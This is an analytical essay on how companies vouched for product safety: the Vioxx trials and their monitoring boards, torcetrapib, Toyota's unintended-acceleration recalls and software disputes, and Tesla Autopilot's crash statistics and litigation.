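### The board that let VIGOR continue

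A monitoring board typically has a handful of members, mostly doctors and at least one statistician. At set intervals, an analyst gives them tables showing the outcomes in each group, which the company's staff are not supposed to see. The members then discuss in private whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Formally they only advise, but a company that ignored them would have to defend itself to regulators and to the ethics committees that approved the trial.

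Stopping a trial at the first bad sign would be a mistake, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A board that tests for a difference five times at the usual 5% level has about a 14% chance of a false alarm even when the drugs are identical. Boards therefore often set a stricter threshold in advance. They also weigh harms differently from benefits, since few people would want to continue a trial just to confirm that a drug kills.

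VIGOR's monitoring board had five members. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a blog post, quotes at length from a National Public Radio (NPR) investigation. When the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt became chair, he and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock. Another member told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck in that period, then found in his records that he had. A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private discussions, and wrote the minutes.

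The board saw the gap in heart problems between the groups widen. At its last meeting, in December 1999, it decided that the problems were not serious enough to stop the study but asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait, but Weinblatt insisted. The company then proposed counting only heart problems reported at least a month before the trial ended, and he agreed. Soon afterwards, while some patients were still taking their pills, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years, at $5,000 a day. Weinblatt told NPR that he had used his independent judgment throughout and that the board had finished its work by the time he signed.

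The board said it let the trial continue because it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. That was a fair scientific difficulty, but it mattered much less for the patients in the trial, because those on Vioxx were worse off than those on naproxen either way. Several experts told NPR that the board should have stopped the trial. They had the benefit of hindsight, and the board in December had seen fewer events than the final count, but it had seen enough to ask for a special analysis.

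The cutoff date also affected the paper published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, which left out three of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx but counted stomach events over a longer period. The omission lowered the relative risk only from 5.00 to 4.25. The paper's presentation probably misled more readers than the omission did. It gave percentages without the number of heart attacks, and it reported the heart attack risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, as 0.2, but the stomach results for Vioxx relative to naproxen.

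The journal's editors published an "expression of concern" about the paper in December 2005. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the investigators from outside Merck, responded in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that he and the others learned of the extra events only six months after the paper came out. He added that one could argue they had no need to know, because those events fell outside the analysis defined in advance.

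### The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck kept citing two Alzheimer's trials as proof that Vioxx was safe for the heart, but more patients were dying on Vioxx than on placebo in both. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) reconstructed what the company knew, using documents that Kronmal had obtained while working for a plaintiff's lawyer. In April 2001 a Merck statistician counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. After adjustment for age and sex, the death rate on Vioxx was about three times as high (confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77).

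In July the company gave the FDA a count of 29 deaths against 17, which showed less harm than the statistician's count it already had. The statistician had used the intention-to-treat method, which keeps all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even after they stop taking the drug. The count for the FDA mostly left out deaths more than 14 days after the last pill. Either method can be right. If a drug does harm only while patients are taking it, including later deaths dilutes the difference between the groups. But if patients stop because the drug is making them ill, leaving out their deaths hides the harm.

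In December 2001 the FDA asked whether the safety board for the trial still running knew about the excess deaths. Merck answered that the trial had no board. Merck had not told the local ethics committees either, because it "does not believe that a safety issue has been identified". The trial continued for about two more years, during which 20 more people died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. Merck argued that the deaths had many causes and showed no pattern that implicated the drug. But when Kronmal analysed the complete data, he found 21 deaths from heart disease on Vioxx and 6 on placebo.

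Krumholz wanted to know whether anyone could have detected the risk sooner. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *No early warning system*, he asked for Merck's raw trial data when lawyers approached him to testify. In 2009, Ross, Krumholz and colleagues published an analysis of 30 placebo-controlled trials with about 20,000 patients. By June 2001, patients on Vioxx were 35% more likely to have had a clot or died than those on placebo, a difference on the border of statistical significance. The evidence was clearer by April 2002, more than two years before the withdrawal. Merck's own pooled analyses from the same period showed no increased risk, mainly because they included fewer kinds of death and covered only a short time after patients stopped taking the drug.

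### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck got its answer from APPROVe, one of the three trials in its combined plan. APPROVe tested whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps by comparing 25 milligrams with placebo in 2,586 patients, and it had an outside monitoring board. Karha and Topol note that the trial excluded people with a history of heart disease. Even so, 45 patients on Vioxx had confirmed clots, compared with 25 on placebo (relative risk 1.96, confidence interval 1.20 to 3.19). That is about one extra case for every 65 people treated with Vioxx for up to three years.

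The board met on 17 September 2004 and advised the investigators to stop the drug. Merck learned of the advice on the evening of 23 September and withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September. Sales of the drug had reached $2.5 billion in 2003. Waxman cites an estimate that between 88,000 and 140,000 Americans may have suffered heart attacks, strokes and other serious complications because of Vioxx.

Merck argued that earlier, shorter trials could not have revealed the risk because event rates in the APPROVe groups did not diverge until after 18 months. In VIGOR, they had diverged after about one month, though at twice the dose. The larger Alzheimer's trial had also shown more clots on Vioxx after 18 months, and fewer before. Merck noticed this in 2003 but attributed it to chance, because the differences in the two periods cancelled out and the pooled trials showed no such trend.

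### Merck's defence

The company defends itself most fully in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*. It says it disclosed VIGOR within a month, had outside experts classify the clots, kept updating its pooled analysis and accepted a label in April 2002 that reported the heart findings. It also says it believed Vioxx was safe because its placebo-controlled trials had shown no excess of clots, and that it acted within a week when one of them did.

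After the withdrawal, Merck's board hired John Martin, a former federal judge, to investigate. The investigation took 20 months and cost $21 million, and his report appeared in September 2006. FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"* quotes its conclusion that there was "no basis" for the charge that senior officials had knowingly endangered patients for profit. The Pharma Marketing Network quotes the team's finding that, before APPROVe, none of the senior scientists had believed that Vioxx caused clots. Scolnick and others told the investigators that they or their relatives had taken the drug until the day of the withdrawal.

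Martin worked for a law firm that Merck was paying. A lawyer not involved in the case told the Los Angeles Times, in *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, "We're not paid to be impartial." Claims Journal (2006) reported that nobody had directly asked the investigators about conflicts of interest. William Bowen, the director who oversaw the inquiry, replied in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Merck Did Nothing Wrong, Martin Report Says* that Merck had not influenced the findings, and that Martin had criticized another company's managers in an earlier investigation. The report did fault some of Merck's sales tactics.

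Martin may well have been right about what the scientists believed. People don't usually give their families a drug they think causes heart attacks. Scolnick's March 2000 email was a first reaction, and he could have changed his mind after seeing the Alzheimer's data. But in January 2001 he was still saying that nobody could rule the danger out, and an executive who believes this has no grounds for calling the drug's heart profile "favorable". Sincere belief also doesn't explain the instruction not to discuss VIGOR with doctors.

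The Vioxx trials were inconclusive. By September 2006 Merck had won four and lost four, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006). Two of the verdicts were overturned, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Vioxx Litigation Documents*. A Texas jury had awarded $253.4 million to a widow, but an appeals court reversed this in 2008 for lack of evidence that Vioxx had caused her husband's death. In New Jersey, a judge threw out one of Merck's victories, partly because of the data missing from the VIGOR paper, and a second jury awarded $20 million. Juries had to decide whether Vioxx had caused one particular person's heart attack, which is much harder to show than that it caused many across all patients. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, without admitting fault.

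### Torcetrapib

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, often called good cholesterol. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks. The drug blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles, and in early trials it raised HDL by more than half. Pfizer acknowledged that it also raised blood pressure by a few points. The company judged that the benefit would be much larger than this harm, and it tested that judgment in a trial called ILLUMINATE before selling the drug. About 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease took a statin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib.

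On 30 November 2006 Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib would be one of the most important compounds of its generation. Two days later the trial's monitoring board advised stopping the trial because 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 on the statin alone. The board had set its threshold in advance as a difference in deaths that chance would produce less than once in 100 trials. Pfizer ended the trial and the whole project the same day, after spending about $800 million.

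Barter and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. There were 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without it, and the drug group had 25% more heart attacks, strokes and similar events. HDL rose by 72%, as Pfizer had hoped, but systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, also rose by 5.4 points. In middle age, a systolic pressure 20 points higher is associated with roughly twice the rate of death from heart disease, so a 5.4-point rise would increase that rate by about 20%. This is too little to explain the 58% increase in deaths, which included deaths from infections and cancer. Barter and colleagues found signs that the drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that affects salt balance.

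Pfizer had therefore identified one danger and probably judged its size about right. It was wrong about the benefit, and it did not know what else the drug was doing. Two later drugs of the same type raised HDL with little or no effect on blood pressure and still failed to prevent heart attacks.

Kindler had no access to the death counts when he spoke, so there is no reason to think he was lying. But his praise was almost no evidence of whether the drug was killing people, because he would have said the same either way.

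### Why one board stopped its trial

The difference in evidence does not explain why the two boards decided differently. Deaths count for more than heart attacks, and crossing a threshold chosen in advance is stronger evidence than finding a pattern among many side effects. But the signal VIGOR's board saw was not faint. By the end of the trial, the imbalance in heart attacks was less likely to be due to chance than the imbalance in deaths that ended ILLUMINATE.

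The VIGOR board's data were harder to interpret than the ILLUMINATE board's. In ILLUMINATE, both groups took the same statin, so any difference had to come from torcetrapib. The trial's main outcome was heart disease, and its board had a rule for stopping the trial over deaths. Merck had designed VIGOR to count ulcers, and the comparison drug might itself have affected the heart. Merck chose that design to get a better label for Vioxx, although it had discussed the clotting problem two years before the first patient enrolled. The VIGOR board eventually asked Merck for the analysis it needed.

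It is uncertain how much the VIGOR board's ties to Merck mattered. Lawsuits and reporters exposed its members' finances in detail, but few people had a reason to examine the torcetrapib board after it stopped a dangerous drug, so similar ties there could have gone unnoticed. No one can show that stock or consulting fees changed a vote, either. The more serious defect is that a Merck employee attended the VIGOR board's private sessions, so the members could not discuss the company's drug without the company hearing.

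Merck's own record suggests that these arrangements mattered more than the firm's character. Merck argued with VIGOR's board for weeks over an analysis, but accepted the advice of APPROVe's board in seven days. APPROVe had a placebo group and a plan for counting clots, so Merck could not attribute a difference in clots to naproxen.

Pfizer's decision was also easier because torcetrapib was not yet on sale, so stopping it meant giving up future income. When the VIGOR results arrived, Vioxx had been in pharmacies for ten months, and a warning would have threatened existing sales and invited lawsuits. About a third of new drugs have safety problems that emerge only after approval, and a monitoring board has no authority over prescriptions. APPROVe's board could advise stopping Vioxx only for the 2,586 people in its trial, and Merck had to decide what to do about the 2 million others who were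 taking it at the time.

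## Toyota and unintended acceleration

Unintended acceleration is any speeding up that the driver didn't ask for, from a slightly fast idle to a car racing down a freeway at 100 miles per hour. Drivers of many makes have reported it for decades. According to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, the road-safety regulator NHTSA investigated Toyotas for it eight times between 2002 and 2010.

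Toyota gave two assurances about unintended acceleration, which people often confuse. In late 2009 it told the public that a floor mat recall had dealt with the root cause, and it later admitted that it had misled the public about the recall. It also maintained that the electronic throttle, which had replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine, was not the cause. Nobody has proved or disproved that claim.

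### What Toyota knew when it said the problem was fixed

A thick rubber mat that slides forward can catch the accelerator pedal and hold it down. In 2007 NHTSA investigated this in the Lexus ES350, which Toyota makes, and suspected several other models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Toyota accepted as accurate in 2014, the company's own investigation at the time showed that most of the suspected models had features that made trapping more likely, such as no gap between a fully pressed pedal and the floor, but Toyota did not tell NHTSA. It negotiated a recall of 55,000 mats and no cars, and someone at the company celebrated in an internal email that this had avoided more than $100 million "in unnecessary costs". Toyota's engineers then set a minimum gap of 10 millimetres, but only for models due a full redesign, so the company kept building cars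 that did not meet its own standard.

On 28 August 2009, four members of a family died near San Diego when the accelerator pedal in their car became trapped. A dealer had lent them the car, a Lexus ES350, with a mat from a larger Lexus, and its previous driver had already reported a trapped pedal to the dealership. NHTSA named eight models it wanted recalled, chosen mainly from drivers' complaints, and in October Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles. When NHTSA asked Toyota about pedal design and how to decide which cars to include, the company did not answer at first. The recall left out the Corolla and the Venza, although Toyota's own measurements showed no gap at all in either model and one of its engineers ranked the Corolla among the three worst for trapping.

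Toyota also knew of a different fault, a plastic part in some pedals that could make them stick partway down. Drivers in Europe had complained about it since 2008, and Toyota's engineers had called it a defect that mattered for safety "because of the possibility of accidents". The company changed the pedals on new cars in Europe and planned the same change in the United States. In September 2009 an American employee listed 39 warranty cases that might involve sticking and gave the problem the highest priority. That month Toyota reproduced the fault in a pedal from an American car, and a manager's presentation to executives listed three confirmed types of unintended acceleration: trapped pedals, sticking pedals, and drivers pressing both pedals at once.

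On 5 October Toyota ordered the American design change as an "urgent" measure. On 21 October it cancelled the order by word of mouth and told staff to put nothing in writing, so that NHTSA wouldn't learn about the sticking pedals.

*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation* quotes two public assurances from the company. On 25 November a spokesperson said, "We're very, very confident that we have addressed this issue." On 23 December Toyota's American website said that the company's measures "address the root cause and will reduce the risk of pedal entrapment".

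Even if the December statement referred only to trapped pedals, it was false, because the Corolla was still on the road with the same weakness. Toyota also hid the problem of sticking pedals. If it thought they were a minor danger, it could have said so. The National Academies' reviewers noted that none of the cases Toyota reported to NHTSA seemed to involve a fully open throttle, although some of the European drivers had described their engines racing to maximum speed.

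In January 2010 Toyota recalled 2.3 million vehicles for sticking pedals and added 1.1 million to its floor mat recall. The addition was its third recall for mats in under three years. Toyota then told Congress that it had discovered the sticking pedals in October 2009 and fixed them within 90 days. After a meeting with NHTSA that January, one employee reportedly said, "Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told."

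In March 2014 Toyota signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company keeps to certain terms. Toyota was charged with one count of wire fraud, admitted misleading consumers by "concealing and making deceptive statements" about both faults, and paid $1.2 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Toyota Motor Corporation*, 2014). *US files charge against Toyota, $1.2B penalty* (Tucker, 2014) reported that the company had already agreed to pay more than $1 billion to owners who sued over their financial losses. Toyota responded to the charge by saying that at the time of the recalls it "took full responsibility for any concerns" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. announces $1.2-billion Toyota settlement*, 2014).

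The agreement also required an independent monitor to check for three years whether Toyota's procedures ensured that its public statements about safety were true, and whether news of American accidents reached its engineers and its chief quality officer for North America. Both faults in the case were mechanical, so the admissions bear on the electronics only by giving people a reason to trust Toyota less.

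### Complaints that the recalls did not cover

In February 2010 a congressional subcommittee questioned Toyota and NHTSA. Its chairman, Bart Stupak, said a staff analysis of Toyota's customer call records had found that about 70% of the sudden accelerations in them involved vehicles covered by neither the mat recall nor the pedal recall (hearing transcript, House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Response by Toyota and NHTSA to Incidents of Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, 2010).

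This figure shows that the recalls could not have fixed most of what customers were complaining about. It doesn't show whether anything was wrong with the other cars, or what. Nobody had verified most of the calls, and a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake may honestly report that the car accelerated on its own. But if floor mats and sticking pedals could not account for most of the complaints, the main remaining explanations were driver error and faulty electronics.

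Toyota was sure that its electronics were not causing unintended acceleration. The *Update Report* (2014) from Safety Research & Strategies, a group critical of the company, quotes Toyota's chief quality officer for North America as saying that Toyota had "not found a single case" with an electronic cause among 4,200 complaints. Stupak said that Toyota also presented a study by the engineering firm Exponent as proof that the electronics could not be responsible. Toyota's lawyers had commissioned the study. Experts who reviewed it for the committee objected that it left out electromagnetic interference and that none of the seven vehicles studied had ever accelerated unintentionally. Henry Waxman, by then chairman of the full committee, said that Toyota had begun studying possible electronic causes only two months before the hearing, and that NHTSA had no electrical or software engineers on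 its staff.

Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, disagreed. He said that Toyota had searched its programs and electronics exhaustively without finding a malfunction, and he warned against assuming a cover-up. Congress asked for an outside investigation, and NHTSA enlisted NASA.

### How the electronic throttle worked

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes how the Camry's throttle worked. The throttle is a valve that controls how much air enters the engine, which mainly determines the engine's power. From the 2002 model year, the Camry controlled this valve electronically instead of through a cable from the pedal. Sensors measured how far the driver had pressed the pedal, a computer calculated how far to open the throttle, and a small motor turned the valve.

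Toyota's designers knew that such a system could fail in ways a cable couldn't, and they built in several controls.

- The pedal had two sensors with deliberately different voltages, so that a fault affecting both in the same way would usually show up as a mismatch. If one sensor failed, the car went into a "limp home" mode that let the throttle open only about 15 degrees beyond idle.
- A second processor monitored the main one, and the motor got power only while both agreed that it should. Without power, springs pulled the valve back almost to idle.
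- If either pedal sensor showed that the driver's foot was off the pedal, the computer cut the fuel whenever the engine exceeded 2,500 revolutions per minute, whatever the position of the valve.
- If the computer failed, or the valve stuck open and let in too much air, the engine shut off.

The driver could also brake, shift to neutral or switch off the engine. NASA found no electrical fault in the throttle system that could disable the brakes. But the brakes get extra force from engine vacuum, and a driver who pumps the pedal while the throttle is wide open soon uses it up. Stopping the car then takes much more effort.

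### What NASA found

NASA's team spent about ten months on the problem, focusing on the 2005 Camry. They examined more than 280,000 lines of software code, modelled how the software controlled the throttle, and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. They also exposed those cars to electromagnetic radiation well above the levels used for certification. This sometimes slowed or stalled the engine but never made it race.

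NASA identified two ways in which the electronics could in theory open the throttle wide without leaving a trouble code in the car's memory. One required two faults in the pedal sensors that together imitated a driver pressing the pedal. David Gilbert, an automotive specialist at Southern Illinois University, had produced something like this by short-circuiting a pedal. In a pedal from an owner's car, NASA found that a thin crystal of tin had grown between two terminals and caused the first of these faults. The throttle in a car with that fault could jump, but it closed when the driver released the pedal. The second fault would have needed a precise electrical resistance at the right moment, and warranty records did not show the trouble codes that NASA would have expected if such faults were common.

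The other possibility was that a software fault in the main processor opened the throttle while the engine otherwise ran normally and the second processor did not detect the fault. The team searched the code for a path that would cause this and found none.

NASA's engineers wrote that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such complex software free of errors, and that the lack of proof that the throttle was at fault "does not vindicate the system". They had not studied faults related to timing margins or assessed how Toyota managed hazards during design, and they couldn't observe what was happening inside the engine computer as it ran.

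The events were also extremely rare, with drivers reporting unintended acceleration about once per 1.4 billion miles. Toyota had reported 35 million miles of system testing between 2005 and 2010. Even if that testing had produced no events, the rule of three would exclude only rates above one per 12 million miles, about 120 times the reported rate.

### How "no fault found" became "no fault exists"

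The U.S. Department of Transportation announced NASA's results in February 2011. Michael Kirsch, who helped lead the NASA team, said in the announcement that NASA had "found no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". The department went further in its own summary, stating that NASA had found no electronic flaws "capable of producing" dangerous acceleration, although NASA had described two theoretical ways it could happen. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, went even further, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

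The failure to find a fault supports LaHood's claim more strongly if the search was likely to detect any fault that existed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an observer initially puts the chance of a dangerous electronic fault at 20%. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting such a fault, a clean result lowers the observer's estimate to about 2%. If it had only a 30% chance, the estimate falls only to about 15%. NASA never estimated how likely its search was to detect a fault, and doing so would have been very hard.

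LaHood had a practical reason to be brief, since millions of owners wanted to know whether they could safely drive to work. He could have told them that any electronic fault must be very rare. The evidence supported that statement, and it would have reassured most of them.

NHTSA looks for defects that have caused a demonstrable hazard on the road. The National Academies' reviewers note that it does not consider it part of its mission to "prove out" electronic systems in general. When its investigators close a case without finding a defect, they may mean only that they lack grounds for a recall, but the public can easily take this as a finding that the car is sound.

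### Bookout v. Toyota

Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry when it crashed in Oklahoma in 2007. She was injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. At the trial in 2013, the software specialist Michael Barr testified for the plaintiffs. His team had spent about 18 months examining Toyota's code in a secure room. In the slides for his testimony, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr argued that the software could cause unintended acceleration.

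The Camry's main processor ran 24 small programs, called tasks, all of which had to keep running. Barr found that changing a single bit of memory could stop one of them. The most important, which he called Task X, converted the accelerator pedal's position into a throttle command. If Task X stopped, the task controlling the throttle motor would keep applying the last command, and pressing or releasing the accelerator would have no effect.

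The fail-safes were supposed to catch such a failure, but according to Barr, Toyota had put all five that NASA described into Task X itself, so they would stop along with it. A timer that should have restarted the computer could not detect that most tasks had died. The second processor could detect that Task X had stopped, but only when the driver's use of the brake changed. For this to happen, a driver who was already braking when the task died would have to take their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

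In one test of this failure, a car set to cruise at 68 miles per hour went past 90, and no fail-safe acted during 30 seconds of acceleration. Engineers also tested the loss of each of the 24 tasks separately. For 15 of them, the car failed to detect the loss in at least one test.

Barr also explained how NASA could have missed this. NASA's engineers had written that both processors had hardware to detect and correct memory errors. Barr said that Toyota had told them this, but the main processor had no such hardware. Toyota had also told NASA that the software used at most 41% of its stack, an area of memory for temporary data. Barr calculated 94%, which left much less room before the data overflowed into other memory. NASA believed that the software kept spare copies of all critical values, but Barr found no copy of the target throttle angle. The second processor's code came from a supplier,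 and neither Toyota nor NASA had reviewed it.

NASA's engineers relied on Toyota for some of their data, though not for their pay or careers. If Barr is right about the memory, their search was considerably less likely to find a fault than it appeared. The plaintiffs had hired Barr, so his account is partisan, but he gave specific figures that Toyota could check. According to Barr, Toyota's expert never rebutted his findings on memory protection or the stack. The expert did argue that the car had several layers of protection and that the check involving the brake was a deliberate fail-safe.

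In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable. It awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, and found that the company had acted with reckless disregard for others' safety. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

The verdict is weaker evidence about the software than it may seem, because jurors in a civil case decide only what probably happened in one crash. Barr thought the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause, because the car had travelled farther than it should have under braking, a witness described the driver as alert and using the brakes, and inspectors found no trapped pedal or mechanical fault. But he conceded that he could not identify the specific software defect with certainty. The tests showed what happens after a task dies, but not how often tasks die on the road.

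Nobody has traced a real crash to the software the way investigators traced the San Diego crash to a mat. This counts in Toyota's favour, but less than it would if a software fault left evidence. A trapped mat is still there after a crash, but restarting the computer erases the signs of a dead task, and the 2005 Camry's crash recorder stored no data from before an impact.

### How much pedal error explains

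Many drivers who report runaway cars have pressed the wrong pedal, and evidence of this predates Toyota's electronic throttle. In the 1980s, owners of the Audi 5000 complained of unintended acceleration at about 20 times the average rate. Government investigators could find no combination of faults that would make the engine race and the brakes fail at the same time without leaving a trace. They concluded that drivers were pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, and suspected that the unfamiliar layout of the pedals and seats was a cause. Carmakers later fitted devices that keep a car in "park" until the driver presses the brake, and reports from driveways and car parks fell substantially, which suggests that most of those drivers had not been braking.

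Complaints about Toyotas also fit this explanation fairly well. NASA found that they rose on some models after the electronic throttle was introduced and fell on others, whereas Waxman had said at the hearing that they increased. Complaints also surged after news coverage. If the electronics had caused a large share of the accelerations, one would expect a clearer pattern.

Such a comparison could still miss a rare fault. NASA gives a rate of about one report a year for every 100,000 vehicles, which would mean about 100 reports a year for a fleet of ten million cars. If electronics caused one in 20 of the reported events, there would be about five such events a year. Nobody could identify these from the complaint totals, but some of them could be fatal.

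NASA concluded that the share of cases due to pedal error could not be estimated accurately. NHTSA had sorted complaints partly by signs that a 1989 study had linked to pedal error, such as a low starting speed and brakes that seemed to fail at the same moment. Using these signs is reasonable, because brakes rarely fail completely and then recover. But a driver who used up the brakes' power assist by pumping the pedal against a stuck throttle might report similar signs. A vehicle fault and pedal error can also combine. The Audi investigators thought that a small surge from a faulty idle control might have startled some drivers into pressing the wrong pedal, and NASA found single electronic faults in the Camry that could cause small surges.

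Toyota had a way to reduce the danger without settling this argument. Brake override software closes the throttle when the driver brakes, and NASA called it a broad defence against electronic, software and mechanical failures. The Lexus in the San Diego crash didn't have it, but Toyota later added it to recalled cars with keyless ignition. Barr argued that the Camry's second processor could have restarted the main one whenever the driver was braking and the throttle failed to close, at no extra cost per car. Neither measure would help a driver who pressed the accelerator by mistake.

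## Tesla Autopilot and Waymo: two ways of vouching for self-driving software

Toyota designed its electronic throttle to carry out the driver's commands. Software from Tesla and Waymo steers and brakes as well as accelerates. Tesla's Autopilot assisted a driver, who had to watch the road and take over as soon as the software made a mistake. Waymo's taxis have no driver, so the software has to handle problems itself, with occasional advice from remote staff.

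Both companies support their assurances with crash statistics. Tesla's figures compare different kinds of driving, so they show little about Autopilot. Waymo's comparison is much sounder and supports the claim that its taxis injure fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance. But Waymo has also told regulators several times that it had fixed a particular fault, and similar incidents followed.

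### What Autopilot asked of the driver

Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a set distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Tesla's manuals told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their attention on the road. The known risk was that drivers with little to do would stop watching. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't order recalls, raised this risk in 2017, after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida and the Tesla's driver died. It recommended that Tesla and other carmakers find a better way to sense whether the driver was paying attention.

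Tesla's main check on driver attention was a sensor that detected whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it detected none, the car flashed a warning, then sounded one, and eventually shut off Autosteer for the rest of the drive. But a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. In 2021 Tesla also began using the driver-facing camera in cars that had one.

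A company can reasonably attach conditions to an assurance, as infusion pump makers do when they specify that trained nurses must use the pumps. But Tesla's assurance applied only if the driver stayed attentive, so it didn't cover driver inattention, the risk that Autopilot's warnings had to control.

Tesla was not unusual in this. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, rated the safeguards of 14 such systems and gave its lowest grade to 11 of them, including both of Tesla's.

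### Tesla's crash figures

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles its cars drove with Autopilot and one for every 993,000 miles they drove without it. It put the American average at one crash per 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures mean Autopilot made a Tesla more than six times safer.

However, people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile because they have no crossings or oncoming traffic. Suppose a driving aid has no effect, and cars crash once every 3 million miles on freeways and once every 750,000 miles on other roads. Suppose also that freeways make up 90% of the miles people drive with the aid but only 30% of the miles they drive without it. Cars would then crash once every 2.3 million miles with the aid and once every 970,000 miles without it, so the aid would seem to make driving 2.4 times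 safer.

Drivers can also switch the software off in snow or heavy traffic, so those harder miles are counted as miles driven without it. Tesla sensibly counted a crash against Autopilot if the system had been on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so the crash still counted if the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment.

The national average is an even worse benchmark. Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, such as a seat belt tensioner, whereas national totals rely on police reports. NHTSA noted in 2024 that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. It also found that Tesla did not learn of every Autopilot crash, because a car can report one only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna survives. Teslas are also newer than most cars on American roads. When Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, adjusted an earlier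 set of Tesla's figures for road type and drivers' ages, much of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

These objections don't show that Autopilot was dangerous. It may have prevented some crashes, because the gap may be too large for the mix of roads alone to explain. To check, outsiders would need the number of crashes and miles driven on each type of road, which Tesla's quarterly figures for Autopilot did not include.

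### The 2023 recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked at accident scenes. It reviewed 956 crashes. In at least 13 fatal crashes, drivers had apparently misused the system in ways that Tesla could have foreseen. In 59 crashes, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. In 19 of those, the driver would have seen it at least ten seconds before, which suggests that most of those drivers were not watching the road.

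In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It told NHTSA that it disagreed with the agency's analysis but would send a software update. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on Autosteer away from freeways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update had worked. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, but that number is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The agency also objected that owners had to choose to turn on part of the update and could easily turn it off again. This criticism is stronger because it doesn't depend on counting crashes, and the drivers most likely to turn off a warning about inattention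 are probably the ones who need it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, but Tesla went to trial.

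In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts as $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages shared between them. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the car had no defect, that McGee alone was to blame, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

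Tesla appealed the verdict. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技. They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. They argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation and that Florida law sets such a limit. The dispute is about how much Tesla should pay and has little bearing on how well its warnings worked.

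Tesla's defence is a reasonable argument about blame. The jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility elsewhere, and Tesla pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, so he might have crashed in any car. But the defence counts against Tesla's assurance, because a driver searching for a phone at 62 miles per hour is an extreme example of the inattention that its warnings had to prevent.

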